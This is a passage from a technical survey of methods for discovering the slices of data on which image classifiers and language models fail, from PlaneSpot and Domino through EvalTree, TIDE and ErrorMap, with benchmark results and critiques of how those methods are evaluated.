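*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot reduces the classifier's internal representation of each image to two dimensions, because clusters are usually easier to find in fewer dimensions. It adds the classifier's confidence in the correct category as a third dimension and clusters the resulting points. It then ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so a large cluster with many errors comes before a tiny one that is all errors.

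In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) wanted the errors in each slice to have the same cause, and they looked for that cause in the training data. The influence of a training example on a test example estimates how much the model's error on the test example would change if someone retrained the model without the training example. Two test examples belong together if the same training examples influenced both in the same way. A complete record of the influences on a test example would need one number for every training example, so InfEmbed instead computes a short list (usually 100 numbers) for each example. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the influence of one example on the other. InfEmbed then clusters the test examples by their lists.

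On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, InfEmbed put vine snakes and analog clocks in one slice. The training images that most hurt the model's performance on this slice all contained clock hands, which look somewhat like thin snakes. A person listing candidate groups in advance would be unlikely to include this one.

### Why researchers plant faults

When an algorithm reports an unexpected slice of the data, it may have found a real blind spot or grouped some errors arbitrarily. It is also hard to tell what the algorithm missed, because nobody can list every coherent subset of a photograph collection. Researchers get around both problems by planting known faults in a model.

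Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases made from photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity. In each case, they made one kind of example rare in the training data, tied a category to an irrelevant feature, or mislabeled some of the examples in one group. Domino accurately identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In photographs, it ranked the right name first for 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on the type of fault. The researchers warned that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security. This warning seems fair, since Domino missed nearly two thirds of the planted slices.

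A model trained on real photographs will also have blind spots that nobody planted, and an algorithm that finds one of those gets no credit for it. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem in SpotCheck, a test that uses images simple enough for them to list every feature. Each image contains coloured shapes, and the classifier has to detect whether one of them is a square. A blind spot is a combination of features, for instance a square together with a circle. In the training data, every image with that combination has the wrong label, while the test labels are all correct. The resulting classifiers were about 99% accurate outside their blind spots and almost always wrong inside them. Plumb and colleagues made 100 pairs of dataset and classifier, each with one to three blind spots.

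A group reported by an algorithm belongs to a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's images are in that blind spot. The algorithm has found a blind spot if the groups belonging to it together contain at least 80% of the blind spot's images. So an algorithm that reports "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" has found the blind spot "zebras". The discovery rate is the share of blind spots found, and the false discovery rate is the share of reported groups that belong to no blind spot.

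Plumb and colleagues compared Domino and PlaneSpot with Spotlight, which searches for regions of high error, and Barlow, which uses a decision tree. They also ran a version with real photographs from COCO, a large public collection, and planted faults such as a failure to recognise an animal in pictures of elephants with people.

| Method | Discovery rate, artificial images | False discovery rate, artificial images | Discovery rate, photographs |
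|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The false discovery rates leave out classifiers on which a method found nothing, which probably makes the weaker methods look better than they are. On photographs, the discovery rates are lower even though Plumb and colleagues relaxed both 80% thresholds to 50%. They could not compute a false discovery rate there, because the classifiers might have had faults besides the planted ones. They left out 25 of the 90 photograph experiments because the classifier had not learned all the faults they tried to teach it.

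When a classifier had two or three blind spots instead of one, every method found a smaller share of them, and false discoveries were more common. Much of this happened because the methods merged separate blind spots. If an algorithm puts two blind spots of 100 images each into one group of 200, each blind spot makes up only half of the group. Both then count as missed and the group counts as a false discovery, even though every image in it is a real failure. A developer would also struggle to say what the images had in common. The merging may occur because methods that use the model's errors to form groups make any two sets of confident errors look alike. Most models presumably have more than three blind spots, so Domino's own benchmark, with one planted fault per model, was an easy test.

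Most of the methods were also worse at finding narrowly defined blind spots. Each method also has settings, which Plumb and colleagues tuned on 20 extra experiments where they already knew the blind spots. A developer with a real model cannot do this. Two settings of Spotlight did equally well on average but differed considerably in whether they found broad or narrow blind spots.

InfEmbed later beat Domino on eight of nine combinations of fault and data type in Domino's benchmark. In a partial replication of SpotCheck, Wang and colleagues found 91% of the blind spots with InfEmbed and 85% with PlaneSpot, but InfEmbed had a higher false discovery rate (15%, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot). Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that the faults in their own tests, on both artificial images and photographs, came from deliberately wrong labels and may differ from faults that arise naturally.

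### What people concluded from the slices

Before a company whose cars miss stop signs can fix the problem, someone has to look at photographs of the failures and identify the cause. If that person wrongly blames snow, the company will waste money on extra winter driving. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people who look at a slice reach the right conclusion.

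They trained a classifier on COCO photographs without planting any faults. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four slices from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot. As a baseline, they also drew four random samples per object from the photographs in which the classifier had failed to detect it. This gave 60 slices, 20 from each source.

The 15 participants were computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. Each slice appeared as 20 photographs, with red borders around the misclassified ones. The participant described a group on which the classifier seemed to do badly, selected the photographs that fitted the description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three participants saw each slice, and the study collected 180 hypotheses in total.

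To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues searched the collection for photographs of the same object that matched the description. They used CLIP to rank the candidates and labelled up to 40 matches by hand. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the classifier's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a sample of 100 photographs of that object. They could not find 15 matching photographs for 44 of the hypotheses, which left 136.

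Of these, 70 were correct (51%). The share was 35% for the baseline of random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino's result was significantly better than the baseline, so PlaneSpot, which did best on SpotCheck, may not have helped people more than random errors did. The study is small, though. The three hypotheses about a slice are not independent, so each percentage rests on at most 20 slices. With only 15 photographs, a single error changes the measured accuracy by almost seven points. The 44 discarded hypotheses may also have described rare kinds of photograph, where unnoticed faults are most likely.

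Participants found the algorithms' slices easier to describe than the random ones. On average, about 13 of the 20 photographs fitted the description they wrote, compared with nine for the random slices. Earlier researchers had taken such coherence as a sign that an algorithm worked. But the number of matching photographs had almost no correlation (0.06) with whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms.

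People also disagreed about what a slice showed, which a developer working alone would not notice. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for ten of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot (25%), including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 12 slices, all three descriptions differed.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Plumb and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises 90% of photographs of zebras with people, perhaps the same rate as for zebras alone. Given 1,000 photographs of zebras with people, it fails on 100, and an algorithm that favours errors could return exactly those 100 as a slice. Every picture in the slice shows zebras with people, and the classifier's accuracy on it is 0%. Anyone looking at the slice would wrongly conclude that the classifier cannot recognise zebras when people are present, because the slice is a biased sample of the photographs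 that fit its description.

Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms are designed to return subsets with many errors. A holdout set does not necessarily help. If the algorithm uses the model's errors to decide which new examples belong to the slice, the slice will have a high error rate on the holdout set too. A developer has to turn the slice into a description, find all the examples that fit it, whether the model got them right or wrong, and compute the lift on those. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that collects every example that meets a criterion stated in words. The paper treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses and SemSlicer as a way of testing them.

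In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model first writes descriptions of conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A model that reads both images and text then scores how well each object fits each condition. *GH-ESD* keeps a condition if errors become more common as the score rises. On a benchmark of real errors that three experts had sorted into types, the top ten examples for a condition were correct 73% of the time, compared with 63% for the best competing method. The main version of the check looks for the steepest rise in errors within any range of scores, which makes false alarms more likely, so a developer should still confirm the conditions it keeps on new data.

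### Slices built from the model's own concepts

Domino names slices using CLIP, which has no information about how the classifier reached its answers. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by working with concept bottleneck models. These models first estimate whether each concept on a list, such as "medium size" or "lake", is present, and then predict a category from those estimates alone. A wrong category must therefore come from a wrong concept estimate or from the step that combines the estimates.

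CB-SLICE first finds the concepts that matter to the errors. It sets each concept to absent and then to present, and measures how far the model's output moves. If the model gives concept i a probability cᵢ, the concept's score is

Tᵢ = (1 − cᵢ) · D(ŷ with i absent ‖ ŷ) + cᵢ · D(ŷ with i present ‖ ŷ),

where ŷ is the model's original set of category probabilities and D measures how much two such sets differ. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors in each category and keeps the concepts with the highest averages. It then clusters the errors by the model's estimates for these concepts, favouring clusters whose members share both the true concepts and the mistakes about them. Finally, it changes the concepts again to see which ones do most to determine membership of each cluster, and uses those as the explanation.

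Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four image datasets with known faults, each with two versions of the model. Between 78% and 100% of the top ten images in the matching slices came from the known fault, compared with between 41% and 86% for Domino on the same models. A competing method did as well as CB-SLICE only once.

The explanations can also correct a developer's idea of a fault. In a dataset of land birds and water birds, the model got about 80% of the land birds photographed over water right, although researchers have long treated these images as a known weakness. One slice of errors involved land birds that the model had wrongly judged to be of medium size, a feature it associated with water birds. In another dataset, where the task is to add two handwritten digits, CB-SLICE found that the model often read a 3 on the right as a 2. In other slices the model had all the important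 concepts right but still chose the wrong category, usually because the combination was rare in training. A developer would fix the misread digits by improving how the model recognises them, and the rare combinations by adding more examples of them.

CB-SLICE forms its slices from errors only, so every slice has an error rate of 100%. The zebra problem therefore applies in full, and the developer still has to measure accuracy on all inputs that share the named concepts. The method also requires a reasonably complete list of concepts and a concept bottleneck model, in which every answer must pass through a layer of named concepts. An ordinary language model has no such layer, and Konforti and colleagues tested the method only on images.

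### From photographs to language models

The methods transfer most easily to text when the model chooses from a fixed set of labels. Wang and colleagues ran InfEmbed on a program that sorts news stories into four categories. Nine slices contained more than 90% of the program's 475 errors. In one, the program had labelled 45 business stories as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries such as Nigeria. In another slice, of 139 stories, the program had labelled 93% as business, while the dataset's label was science and technology for 94%. Many of these stories were about companies like Intel and Google, so the dataset's labels may have been wrong. The first slice's accuracy of 0% does not mean that the program fails on all business stories that mention a country, because InfEmbed's lists reflect how far each prediction was from the label and so tend to separate wrong answers from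 right ones on similar stories.

With text, an algorithm can also search for words directly, without embeddings. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) presents PREMISE, a method for text classifiers that looks for a short list of word patterns that distinguishes wrong predictions from right ones. In tests, it recovered known patterns. *Discover, Explanation, Improvement* (2022), an early benchmark for slice detection in text, assumes that each example belongs to one slice and that a single feature defines each slice. The paper predicts that this will be too simple for large language models, which is surely right, since a question can be long, legal and in Bangla at once.

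Language models pose a harder problem because questions on the same subject can be difficult for different reasons. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined this with MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted into 49 skills, and with parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They treated a skill or subject as a known weakness if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. On MathCAMPS, GPT-4o had one such weakness, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which together accounted for 37.6%.

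Then they hid the labels and tried to recover the weaknesses automatically. One method, IntegrAI, clusters embeddings and has a language model describe each cluster. In a much cruder method, GPT-4o gets all the wrong answers and has to say what they have in common. The crude method scored higher in five of seven comparisons and tied in one. Adding the tested model's written reasoning did not reliably help any method. The score measures how well a method recovers known weaknesses and does not penalize false ones. A method that uses only wrong answers can report false weaknesses, because those answers don't show whether the model gets most similar questions right.

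One remedy, used in *ProbeLLM* (2026), is to add a written description of how the answer went wrong to each question before embedding and clustering. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, instead groups questions mainly by which of 18 models fail on them and gives meaning only a small weight. Grouping 1,253 difficult questions by meaning alone left 45% of them in no group, compared with 3% for Saban's method. Most of the groups his method produced combined questions from different benchmarks, for example general knowledge with programming.

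Saban also used the groups to choose a small test for a new model. With 50 questions spread across the groups, the ranking of the model's weak areas had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from all the questions. The correlation was 0.64 with 50 questions spread across the benchmarks and 0.34 with 50 random questions. With 100 questions, spreading them across the benchmarks worked as well as spreading them across the groups.

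It is less clear that the groups are real. More than half of the results were missing, because 12 of the models had no scores on three of the six benchmarks. Saban filled each gap with the model's average, which gives questions from those benchmarks many identical values and may cause them to be grouped together. Saban also shuffled the results 1,000 times and found that the groups never fitted the shuffled data as well as the original. But the groups had been fitted to the original data, so they would nearly always fit shuffled data worse, even if they reflected only noise. A fair test would form new groups after each shuffle.

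Developers can also have a language model write a short report on each error and then group the reports. According to *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), standard clustering of such reports agrees poorly with the groups that people make. When GPT-4o sorted all the reports at once, it reproduced the intended groups perfectly for 100 artificial reports, but with 1,000 the agreement fell to 0.05, where 0 is chance level. Agreement stayed much higher when the model built up the groups step by step.

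Errors in computer code can be simpler to group. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reports that three simple text filters caught 51.7% of the errors that Qwen-7B, a small open model, made when writing in a specialised programming language. One filter caught 35% of the errors by checking for three operators that do not exist in the language. Any program that uses one of these operators is wrong, so this pattern cannot mislead a developer as the zebras could.

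In ordinary prose, there may be no clear line between right and wrong outputs. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) therefore looks for places where one model does better than another. It takes existing text, records the probability that each of two models gave to every word, and combines the two probabilities with an embedding of the word in its context. A small network then breaks each combination into a few recurring features. Each feature defines a group, so a word can belong to several groups. On about 80 million words, larger models were better than smaller ones at predicting archaic spelling and vernacular. The comparison cannot reveal a weakness that both models share. The evidence that the groups are meaningful comes largely from reading them, a method that the study by Johnson and colleagues gives reason to distrust.

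A person can instead guide the search as it runs. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, used the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B to sort online comments from a toxicity dataset. Their program repeatedly picks the comment it classifies with the least confidence and requests a label for whether it belongs to the slice. For comments that drew "disagree" reactions, the program classified membership with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. The researchers used existing labels in place of a person's answers and measured only whether the program could recognise members of a slice, so a developer would still have to check whether the model does worse on them. A few hundred labels were enough for comments about women or Christians, which tend to share vocabulary. Comments that drew "sad" reactions have less vocabulary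 in common, and for those the program had barely improved after nearly 1,000 labels.

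## Breaking down benchmark results by skill and by type of error

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers use to score and compare models. After a run, the developer has each question, the model's answer and a grade for that answer, and can start looking for weaknesses without collecting more data.

A developer can group a model's failures by the skill the questions require or by the type of error in the answers. A model that fails many trigonometry problems may use the wrong identities, or it may apply the right ones and then make arithmetic mistakes. The developer needs the breakdown by skill to predict which questions the model will fail, and the breakdown by type of error to decide what to fix.

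### Labelling questions by skill

In *QualEval*, Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) had a language model read a benchmark a few questions at a time and propose a list of subject areas and sub-tasks. The model then scored how relevant each one was to each question. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best allocation under constraints, assigned every question two subject areas and two sub-tasks. It maximised total relevance while keeping the size of each category close to a preset share. Three machine-learning practitioners checked 100 questions and, on average, judged 84% of the subject areas and 90% of the sub-tasks correct.

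The skills a question requires are often clear only from its solution. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) therefore had GPT-4o solve each question step by step and name the skill it used in each step, from general ("perception") to specific ("treble clef recognition"). The 46,000 questions, from 12 benchmarks, yielded about 128,000 different skill names, but only 278 applied to at least 100 questions. Three other models judged 94.1% of a sample of the skill names relevant, and the share was about the same for questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. In a smaller check, people judged 95.7% relevant.

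The resulting groups are called skill-slices. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, had overall accuracies within 0.4% of each other, but Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. To test whether such differences carry over to new questions, Moayeri and colleagues sent each question to the model with the highest accuracy on the skills the question required, calculated without that question. This raised accuracy by up to 3.2% compared with using any one of the models for every question.

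QualEval produces a flat list of categories, so someone has to decide in advance how specific they should be. A single "algebra" category may hide a weakness in one branch of algebra, but if there are thousands of categories, most will contain too few questions to test.

### Building a tree of skills

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this choice by arranging the questions in a tree, with broad skills near the root and narrow ones further out. It aims to produce a weakness profile, a plain-language list of the capabilities on which a model does poorly.

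EvalTree first gives a language model each question with its solution and asks for a phrase that describes the skill required, without details from the question. It then embeds the phrases and uses them to divide the questions into clusters. It tries every number of clusters from two to ten and keeps the division with the highest silhouette score, which measures how much closer the members of a cluster are to each other than to the nearest other cluster. It divides each cluster again in the same way until no division scores above zero or only single questions remain. A language model then works upwards from the single questions, describing each cluster by summarising the descriptions of the clusters directly below it.

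Every cluster is a node of the tree, and the clusters directly below it are its children. The questions are all graded, so the developer can calculate the model's accuracy at every node. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of the questions right at a node about combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% at a node about analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. The model dates from 2024, and current models would score far higher on both.

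### Testing a node

To extract weaknesses, the developer chooses a threshold accuracy, τ. At each node, a binomial test gives the probability that a model with a true accuracy of τ would get so few questions right. If that probability is below 5%, the node passes the test for weakness.

Suppose τ is 50% and a geometry node has 40 questions, of which the model gets 12 right. With a true accuracy of 50%, the chance of 12 or fewer right answers is

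Σ C(40, k) / 2⁴⁰, summed over k = 0 to 12, which is about 0.0083.

The "geometry" node passes the test, but EvalTree reports a node only if all its children with at least 20 questions pass too. This node has two children with 20 questions each. The model gets 4 questions right on the trigonometry child (p = 0.006), which passes, and 8 on the child about areas (p = 0.25), which fails. EvalTree therefore moves down and reports trigonometry as a weakness instead of geometry, assuming that none of the trigonometry node's own children has 20 questions. If the model had got only 5 of the questions about areas right (p = 0.02), EvalTree would have reported geometry as a whole and not moved down to its children.

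EvalTree forms its groups without using the grades, so a node's accuracy doesn't have the bias in the zebra example. But EvalTree tests many nodes, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for multiple testing and instead rely on the choice of τ to deal with it.

That gives partial protection. In a node of 40 questions with τ at 50%, the node counts as weak if the model gets 14 or fewer right. This happens 4% of the time if the model's true accuracy there is exactly 50%, but only about 0.12% of the time if its true accuracy is 60%. So a developer who sets τ well below the model's average will get few false alarms but will also miss milder weaknesses. Controlling the share of false findings still requires a correction such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

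Zeng and colleagues also checked the extracted nodes on held-out questions. They placed each question in the tree according to the skill it tests, and accuracy on questions assigned to weak nodes was generally below τ.

### Planted weaknesses and targeted training

As in the tests of slice discovery, the researchers needed cases where they knew the right answer, so they wrote ten weaknesses for MATH, such as solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its roots. They then simulated the grades of an imaginary model that answered a question involving m of the weaknesses correctly with probability p × dᵐ. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.2, the model had a 70% chance of answering an ordinary question correctly, 14% for a question involving one weakness and 2.8% for a question involving two.

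*EvalTree* compares its method with QualEval and with TextDiff, which adapts a technique from *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022). The original technique looks for a statement that is true more often of one set of texts than of another. TextDiff gives GPT-4o 50 questions that the tested model failed and 50 that it passed, and has it list 20 possible weaknesses. TextDiff then measures the tested model's accuracy on all the questions that match each possible weakness and keeps those with the lowest accuracy.

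Precision here is the share of questions under a reported weakness that involve a planted weakness, averaged over the reported weaknesses. Recall is the share of questions under a planted weakness that the reported weaknesses cover, averaged over the planted weaknesses. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The table shows the results for profiles of ten weaknesses with d = 0.2.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
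|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 48% | 95% | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 35% | 99.8% | 0.52 |
| EvalTree | 71% | 81% | 0.75 |

QualEval reached almost perfect recall because its descriptions were so broad. One was "Employing logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies", which describes most of mathematics. EvalTree named Vieta's formulas, while the other two methods reported only general difficulty with polynomials and their roots. EvalTree missed more of the affected questions, but a developer could act on what it found.

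The comparison may make EvalTree look slightly better than it is. GPT-4o mini wrote EvalTree's skill labels and also decided, for the scoring, which questions belonged to each weakness. TextDiff used the same decisions when choosing its weaknesses, which the researchers regard as an unfair advantage for TextDiff. The researchers also had to write their own version of QualEval because its code was not yet public. A fall from 70% to 14% is much larger than most real weaknesses, although EvalTree also did better at most profile sizes in the tests with smaller falls.

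A profile should also help a developer improve the model. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 128 practice problems with solutions, each aimed at a weakness that EvalTree had found, and trained a small model on them, repeating the training five times. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 48.7% to 52.4% on MATH, about 2.5 times the gain from training on the same number of general mathematics problems. On DS-1000, a test of data-science programming, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B rose from 29.2% to 36.9%. Problems based on profiles from TextDiff and QualEval helped less.

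The programming result depended on how the researchers built the tree. With a different clustering algorithm, which always splits a node in two, the model reached only 33.4% on DS-1000. The same change made almost no difference on MATH (52.9%).

### Tests on newer models

*TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran EvalTree on five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and four benchmarks. For each benchmark, it used half of 3,000 questions to find groups of questions on which a model was weak, and the other half to check whether those groups had the same order of severity. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. EvalTree's median was 0.35 over the 19 combinations of model and benchmark that had a result, and for Claude Opus 4.6 on one benchmark it was −0.87. A developer who used EvalTree's ranking to decide which weakness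 to fix first would often have chosen badly.

The alternative, TIDE, uses the grades to build the tree. At each node, a language model without access to the tested models' answers proposes several ways to divide the questions, such as by topic or solution strategy. For a single model, TIDE favours the division that most reduces the variance of the grades, which is a(1 − a) for accuracy a. A node with 70% accuracy has a variance of 0.21. Dividing it into equal halves with accuracies of 90% and 50% reduces the average variance by 0.04, to 0.17, while dividing it into halves that both have 70% accuracy leaves the variance unchanged. For several models, TIDE also favours divisions that separate the models from each other.

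Grouping the questions by their grades risks fitting noise, but TIDE's rank correlations on the other half of the questions were between 0.70 and 1.00. The rankings were probably short, because many of the published correlations are multiples of 0.2, the only values possible when ranking four groups without ties. The individual findings may also rest on few questions. On contract law, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 88.9%, which could be seven and eight right answers out of nine, or 14 and 16 out of 18, so the difference could be a single question.

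Another complaint is that EvalTree's descriptions are too vague. In *COMPREHEND*, Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a node's description applied to the individual prompts under it. On 256 requests from WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users, EvalTree scored 22.6 and their own method scored 41.7. They limited EvalTree to two children per node to make the trees comparable, so the original version might score differently.

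The instructions to the language model that writes the descriptions probably explain part of the gap. EvalTree has it write a description that covers everything in the nodes below. One node in the test with planted weaknesses was described as "Solving and manipulating algebraic, quadratic, and probability equations", and a reader cannot tell which of these the tested model does badly on. COMPREHEND pairs similar prompts, has the language model write the most specific request that both prompts share, and repeats this with the results, so a detail that belongs to only one of the two should drop out.

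### Finding the first mistake in an answer

A tree of questions cannot show which part of an answer failed. *CRAFT* (2026) comes closer to showing this by clustering pairs of a question and one criterion for marking its answer, such as applying a statutory exception. A legal question with five criteria then appears in the tree five times, and a model can meet four and fail the fifth. This works only for benchmarks that come with written criteria.

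*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) starts from wrong answers. In ErrorMap, a language model analyzes each one, given the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three other models' answers that the benchmark marked correct. Those answers help because they usually show the steps, while many benchmarks store only a final result, such as a letter or a number.

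The analyst lists what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting the relevant passage. It then identifies the first major error that led to the wrong result and gives it a short label. Focusing on the first error makes sense because later ones often follow from it, but a single label leaves out any second, independent error.

One problem was to find all positive whole numbers a, b and c whose cubes add up to 2,001. The solutions are 10, 10 and 1 in any order. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found all three orderings in its working but gave only one as its final answer. The analyst labelled this failure "Incomplete solution set". EvalTree would have counted it as evidence of a weakness in number theory or algebra.

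ErrorMap then groups the labels into categories. A language model reads a batch of labels with their frequencies and proposes at most 25 categories. It revises the list as it reads more batches and reviews the result at the end. In a separate step, the model assigns every error to one category. ErrorMap can repeat the process within each category, producing up to three levels of categories. For example, "Missing Required Element" contains "Missing Contextual Details", which contains "Background Context Omission".

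### What 83 models got wrong

ErrorAtlas is a fixed set of 17 error categories for general use. The researchers built it by applying ErrorMap to roughly 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets, a sample of about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset.

The most common category, missing required elements, made up 15.6% of errors and occurred in 82 of the 83 models and 31 of the 35 datasets. For example, when a user asked what the medicine Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug treats, but left out the inactive ingredients. Misread specifications came second, with 11.5%. In these cases the model misunderstood the question or the form the answer should take. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected both categories compared with faulty reasoning and invented facts. If so, developers may be focusing on the wrong problems,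 since a model that reasons well can still leave out part of what the user wanted.

These shares depend heavily on the choice of datasets. Fourteen of the 35 datasets test whether a model can call external software functions correctly, and eight are medical. The shares are very different on three benchmarks of difficult questions (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH).

| Type of error | All 35 datasets | Three difficult benchmarks |
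|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Misread specification | 11.5% | 6% |
| Faulty logic | 9.1% | 35% |
| Wrong identification of a thing or concept | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation | 8.5% | 22% |
| Wrong output format | 7.7% | under 1% |
| Factual error | 5.7% | 3% |

The overall figures are also hard to interpret. The three benchmarks alone have 947 errors of logic, which would be 13% of the 7,049 failures analysed, more than the 9.1% given for all datasets. The overall figures may be averages across datasets instead of shares of all errors. Another list in the paper, also described as running from most to least common, puts faulty logic first and misread specifications fifth. The two supposedly neglected categories are common on both lists, but their exact rank is uncertain.

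A developer can use the fixed categories to see how two versions of a model differ. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.8% higher on average than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of general benchmarks. ErrorMap attributed much of the difference to Pro making fewer computation errors and giving fewer answers with incomplete reasoning. A company that wanted a model for writing could reasonably have concluded that Flash was good enough, although the comparison covers only the kinds of writing in those benchmarks.

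### How far to trust the labels

In these experiments, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, produced the analyses. To check them, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues gave them to another model, Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 91%. To check the categories, they gave Qwen the assigned category and a random wrong one, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. Both tests are fairly easy to pass, because a plausible explanation of an error is hard to reject without solving the problem again, and a random wrong category is usually easy to rule out.

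In a harder test, the researchers reworded the analyst's instructions and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 45% of the pairs, both labels expressed the same idea but one was more complete. Another 30% differed only in how specific they were. The remaining 25% named different errors, though some of these may be two fair descriptions of one mistake. For example, a model that claims messenger RNA carries amino acids to the ribosome could be described as having the fact wrong or as confusing two molecules. Still, a handful of labels is a weak basis for a fix when rewording the instructions could change the error named in a quarter of them.

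The broad categories were more stable. When the researchers reworded the instructions and sampled 15% of failures, they got largely the same list, with 88% precision and 88% recall. With a smaller analyst and a 5% sample, every category matched one in the original list, but only about half of the original categories appeared.

MMLU-Pro reports a manual analysis of GPT-4o's mistakes that attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation. ErrorMap gave a similar distribution. The similarity is encouraging, but two analysts can agree on the totals and still disagree about many of the individual answers.

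The skill labels also come from a language model and have the same problem. For some benchmarks, that model read solutions from GPT-4o mini that may have been wrong. A mislabelled question ends up in the wrong node, which tends to make a real weakness look smaller.

### When the fault lies in the benchmark

A model can also be marked wrong because the question is flawed. The stored answer may be wrong, or the question may have more than one defensible answer. Flawed questions account for a larger share of apparent errors as models improve. Suppose 3% of the stored answers are wrong and a model is always marked wrong on those questions. They cause about 9% of its apparent errors if it answers 70% of the sound questions correctly, and about 61% if it answers 98% of them correctly.

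Faulty questions do the most harm when they fall in the same group. If 10 of the 40 questions in a node have wrong stored answers, a perfect model will score 75% there, and EvalTree with τ at 90% would report a weakness (p = 0.005). More questions of the same quality, or a holdout set, would have the same fault, so the developer has to read the questions to find it.

ErrorMap's instructions help somewhat by allowing the analyst to report that it found no error, but the analyst starts from the premise that the answer is wrong and can see the reference answer. In one MMLU-Pro question, the model reads a speech in which Stalin says that Russia was continually beaten because of its backwardness, and must choose the later Soviet foreign-policy decision that the speech most directly supports. DeepSeek-V3 chose the launch of Sputnik, while the reference answer was the creation of the Warsaw Pact.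 The analyst listed "collective security" among the requirements for a correct answer, although the speech calls for faster industrialisation and does not mention alliances. The reference answer may well be the best option, since a satellite launch is hardly a foreign-policy decision. But an analyst that works backwards from the reference answer could probably justify a wrong one just as fluently.

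Human graders can create false weaknesses too. On Chatbot Arena, people compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. Zeng and colleagues used EvalTree to rank 64 models at every node of a tree built from these votes. At a node labeled as inclusive, ethical and strategic communication, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

The researchers read the requests and found that many were toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 19.5% of the requests at this node, compared with 4.7% across the whole benchmark. GPT-4 and Claude tended to refuse, and voters tended to prefer a model that complied. When one reply was toxic and the other was not, voters chose the toxic one 87% of the time at this node and 51% of the time overall. The 87% figure may rest on few votes, since 33 out of 38 would give exactly the published percentage.

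Whether the low rank is a fault of the models depends on what the developer wants. If a developer had read only the node's description and trained the model to win more of these votes, the model would probably have become more willing to write abuse. EvalTree was still useful because it led someone to look at the few relevant requests.

Neither method can find a weakness on questions that the benchmark does not contain. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) therefore looks for both concepts that a model handles badly and concepts that a benchmark leaves out. A list of missing concepts can help whoever writes the next test, but the developer will not know how the model performs on those concepts until someone writes questions about them.

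## Predicting which questions a model will get wrong

A skill tree may show a developer that a model gets half of its trigonometry questions wrong, but not which half. A good account of a model should let someone estimate, before the model answers a new question, how likely the answer is to be right. This is a stricter test than listing weaknesses, because a plausible list can be false, while anyone can check predictions against the answers.

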